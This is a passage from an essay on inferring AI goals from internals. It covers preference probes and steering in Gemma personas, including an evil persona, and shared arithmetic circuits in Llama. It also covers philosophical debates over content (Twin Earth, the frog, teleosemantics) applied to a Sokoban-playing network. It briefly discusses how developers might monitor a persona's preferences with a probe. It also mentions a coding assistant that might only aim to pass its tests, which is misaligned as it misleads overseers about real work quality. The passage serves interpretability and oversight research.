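The probe on Gemma's activations came to score the harmful tasks higher, while the text encoder's probe did not. The content of the conversation therefore doesn't easily explain the reversal. However, the reversal happened only in Gemma at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both places in Qwen, the gap just shrank.

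A more precise test worked in both models. The researchers gave each model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests, for example from a fascination with talks on AI to a dislike of them. The probe's score favoured the matching task more strongly than any of the other 49 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

To test whether the direction can control choices, the researchers steered Gemma by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. At the strongest settings they report, the probability of choosing a task was about 1% when they subtracted the direction from that task's tokens and about 99% when they added it. A random direction had no effect. Across six other personas, the average probability rose from about 5% to 95%.

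Steering could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. This is evidence against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. The researchers don't rule out that steering works partly by making one of the tasks more noticeable.

In Gemma, one direction can control the choices of personas with opposed preferences, but there is less evidence that these personas normally rely on it equally. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and +0.24 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. The probe was therefore a better predictor than the assistant's utilities, but it explained only about 6% of the variance.

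Removing the direction also left 98 to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. This could be another case of redundancy, since further directions also predicted preferences, though they worked much less well on new topics.

Results from other models are mixed. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering Qwen changed its choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. A probe trained on Qwen's usual assistant did not predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic (correlation −0.10). But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own preferences did. Whether two characters share a direction may therefore depend on the model and on how the model acquired the characters.

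Because Gemma's personas share this direction, a high score on it could mean that the usual assistant favours a harmless task or that an evil persona favours a harmful one. A developer monitoring the model would also need to know which task it is considering. By comparing scores across many tasks, the developer could work out what the current persona prefers.

### Shared circuits

Language models also share more specialized mechanisms between tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and might be expected to move six places around it. The paper identifies 28 units in the model's 18th layer that perform this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

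To test this, they patched activations from the sum 6 + 8 into questions about months, and the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. So after these units compute 14, later layers determine whether the model answers "14" or "February". As with the medical programs' adding circuits, examining these units alone wouldn't reveal a goal.

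However, overlap between circuits isn't always evidence of a shared mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the circuits that five language models use for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. When they described the circuits as sets of large components (attention heads and whole blocks of ordinary units), one method of finding circuits gave circuits that were barely task-specific. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. When they described the circuits as sets of individual units, the difference was 29.4 points.

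The overlap between circuits therefore depends largely on how finely they are described. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, but 14 of these were whole blocks containing thousands of units each, and two tasks can depend on the same block without using the same units in it. Describing circuits unit by unit makes it hard to define one circuit for a whole task, because units that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

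The choice of method also mattered, because the circuits two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits one of them found for different tasks. Feucht and colleagues' result is better evidence of reuse, because they showed that one task could use another's activations and that the answers changed as they predicted.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that language models combine reuse, where one part of a model may contribute to several tasks, with multiple realizability, where several combinations of parts may be able to perform the same task.

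### Twin Earth

In the cases so far, examining more of the network would help identify its goal. The Sokoban network's extension kernels alone don't determine where it sends the boxes, but together with the weights that read the board, they do. Some philosophers argue that even a complete description of a system's insides can leave open what its states are about. Their arguments can apply even when the system's mechanism is clear, and they don't rely on contrived mappings like the one between Putnam's rock and an automaton.

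In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid he called XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth, identical except for the water in their bodies, might both have thought "water is good to drink". Putnam held that the first person meant H₂O and the second meant XYZ, although nothing in their heads accounted for the difference.

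The argument extends to goals. If both people want water, they want different liquids. If someone secretly swapped their glasses, then on this view neither would get what they wanted, even though both would drink happily.

### The frog and the fly

History may matter as well as surroundings. A frog darts out its tongue when a small, dark, moving thing crosses its view. The signal from its eyes to its tongue could be about flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem, which arises when a theory allows several meanings where science and common sense expect one.

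Teleological theories try to solve this problem by appealing to what the frog's parts evolved to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a signal between a producer and a consumer. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the prey-catching system consumes it. The prey-catching system exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it did only when the signal coincided with food. Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food here", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander argues instead that the signal is about small, dark, moving things, because the visual system evolved to detect those. On her view, the frog has detected the pellet correctly.

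Fred Dretske raised the same problem with bacteria that live in oxygen-free mud on the sea floor. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them downwards. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The internal magnets have misled the bacteria if they indicate where there is no oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if they indicate only magnetic north.

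The Sokoban network's goal is also ambiguous, because in training the squares of the target colour were always the squares where a box earned points. Its goal could be to put boxes on squares of that colour or to put them wherever they earn points. If a new version of the game gave points for a different colour, the trained network would presumably keep pushing boxes to the old one. This would be a mistake if we define the network's goal by what training rewarded, but if we define it by what the network reliably brings about, the network would still be pursuing the same goal.

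Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show that evolutionary history can give the wrong answer about what an inner state represents. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents the absence of predators. Pietroski thinks it is more natural to say that the kimu want to see something red. That seems right, because they would presumably walk down among the predators if the only red flowers were in the valley.

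Some philosophers accept a degree of indeterminacy, and Bergman (2024) considers how much a teleological theory can tolerate. If the small, dark, moving things a frog encounters are nearly always flies, the choice between those descriptions may make no practical difference.

### The internalist reply

Internalists reply that the facts that explain behaviour are inside the system. The person on Earth and the duplicate on Twin Earth both reach for the glass for the same reason. Philosophers call the meaning that such duplicates share narrow content. A system's history can affect what it does now only through the changes that history has left inside the system. Two identical copies of a network will respond identically to the same input, even if one came from training and the other from a freak accident.

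This reply is good if the aim is to predict behaviour. Someone with the Sokoban network's complete weights could calculate its move on any board without knowing which squares once earned points. Internalists and their opponents would then disagree only about how to describe the network.

But a goal, as defined here, is a condition that a system brings about, and it may lie outside the system. Suppose two warehouses use identical copies of the Sokoban network to direct their robots. Both networks perform the same calculations, but one system ships the boxes because the target colour marks a loading bay, while the other destroys them because the colour marks a shredder. An internalist could correctly say that both systems have the narrower goal of moving boxes to marked squares, but an owner who wants to know whether the boxes will survive also has to find out what the colour marks.

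Teleological theorists can accept part of the reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can hold that surroundings and history determine what a state refers to and still find narrow content useful.

### What to find out besides the mechanism

To work out which goal a mechanism serves, an observer needs to know what its inputs stand for and what uses its output. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call represents leopards and the second eagles, because those are the dangers the responses protect against. Similarly, the number 14 in Llama becomes a month only because later layers convert it into one.

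The observer may need a case in which two possible goals lead to different behaviour, as with the coding assistant that might only be aiming to pass its tests. Taufeeque and colleagues created one to test the Sokoban network's apparent preference for short routes. The network usually pushes a box along the shortest path, as we would expect if it were trying to save steps. But a shorter path also takes less time to plan, so the network might choose whichever path it finishes planning first.

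The researchers built a level with a path of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 on the right. They inserted two partial plans into the network's activations, each with two squares left to fill in. Both plans reached the target, and the network chose the longer path because that path's activation was stronger. When they left three squares to fill in on the left and two on the right, the network chose the shorter path. It therefore wasn't comparing path lengths, even though it normally behaves as if it were.
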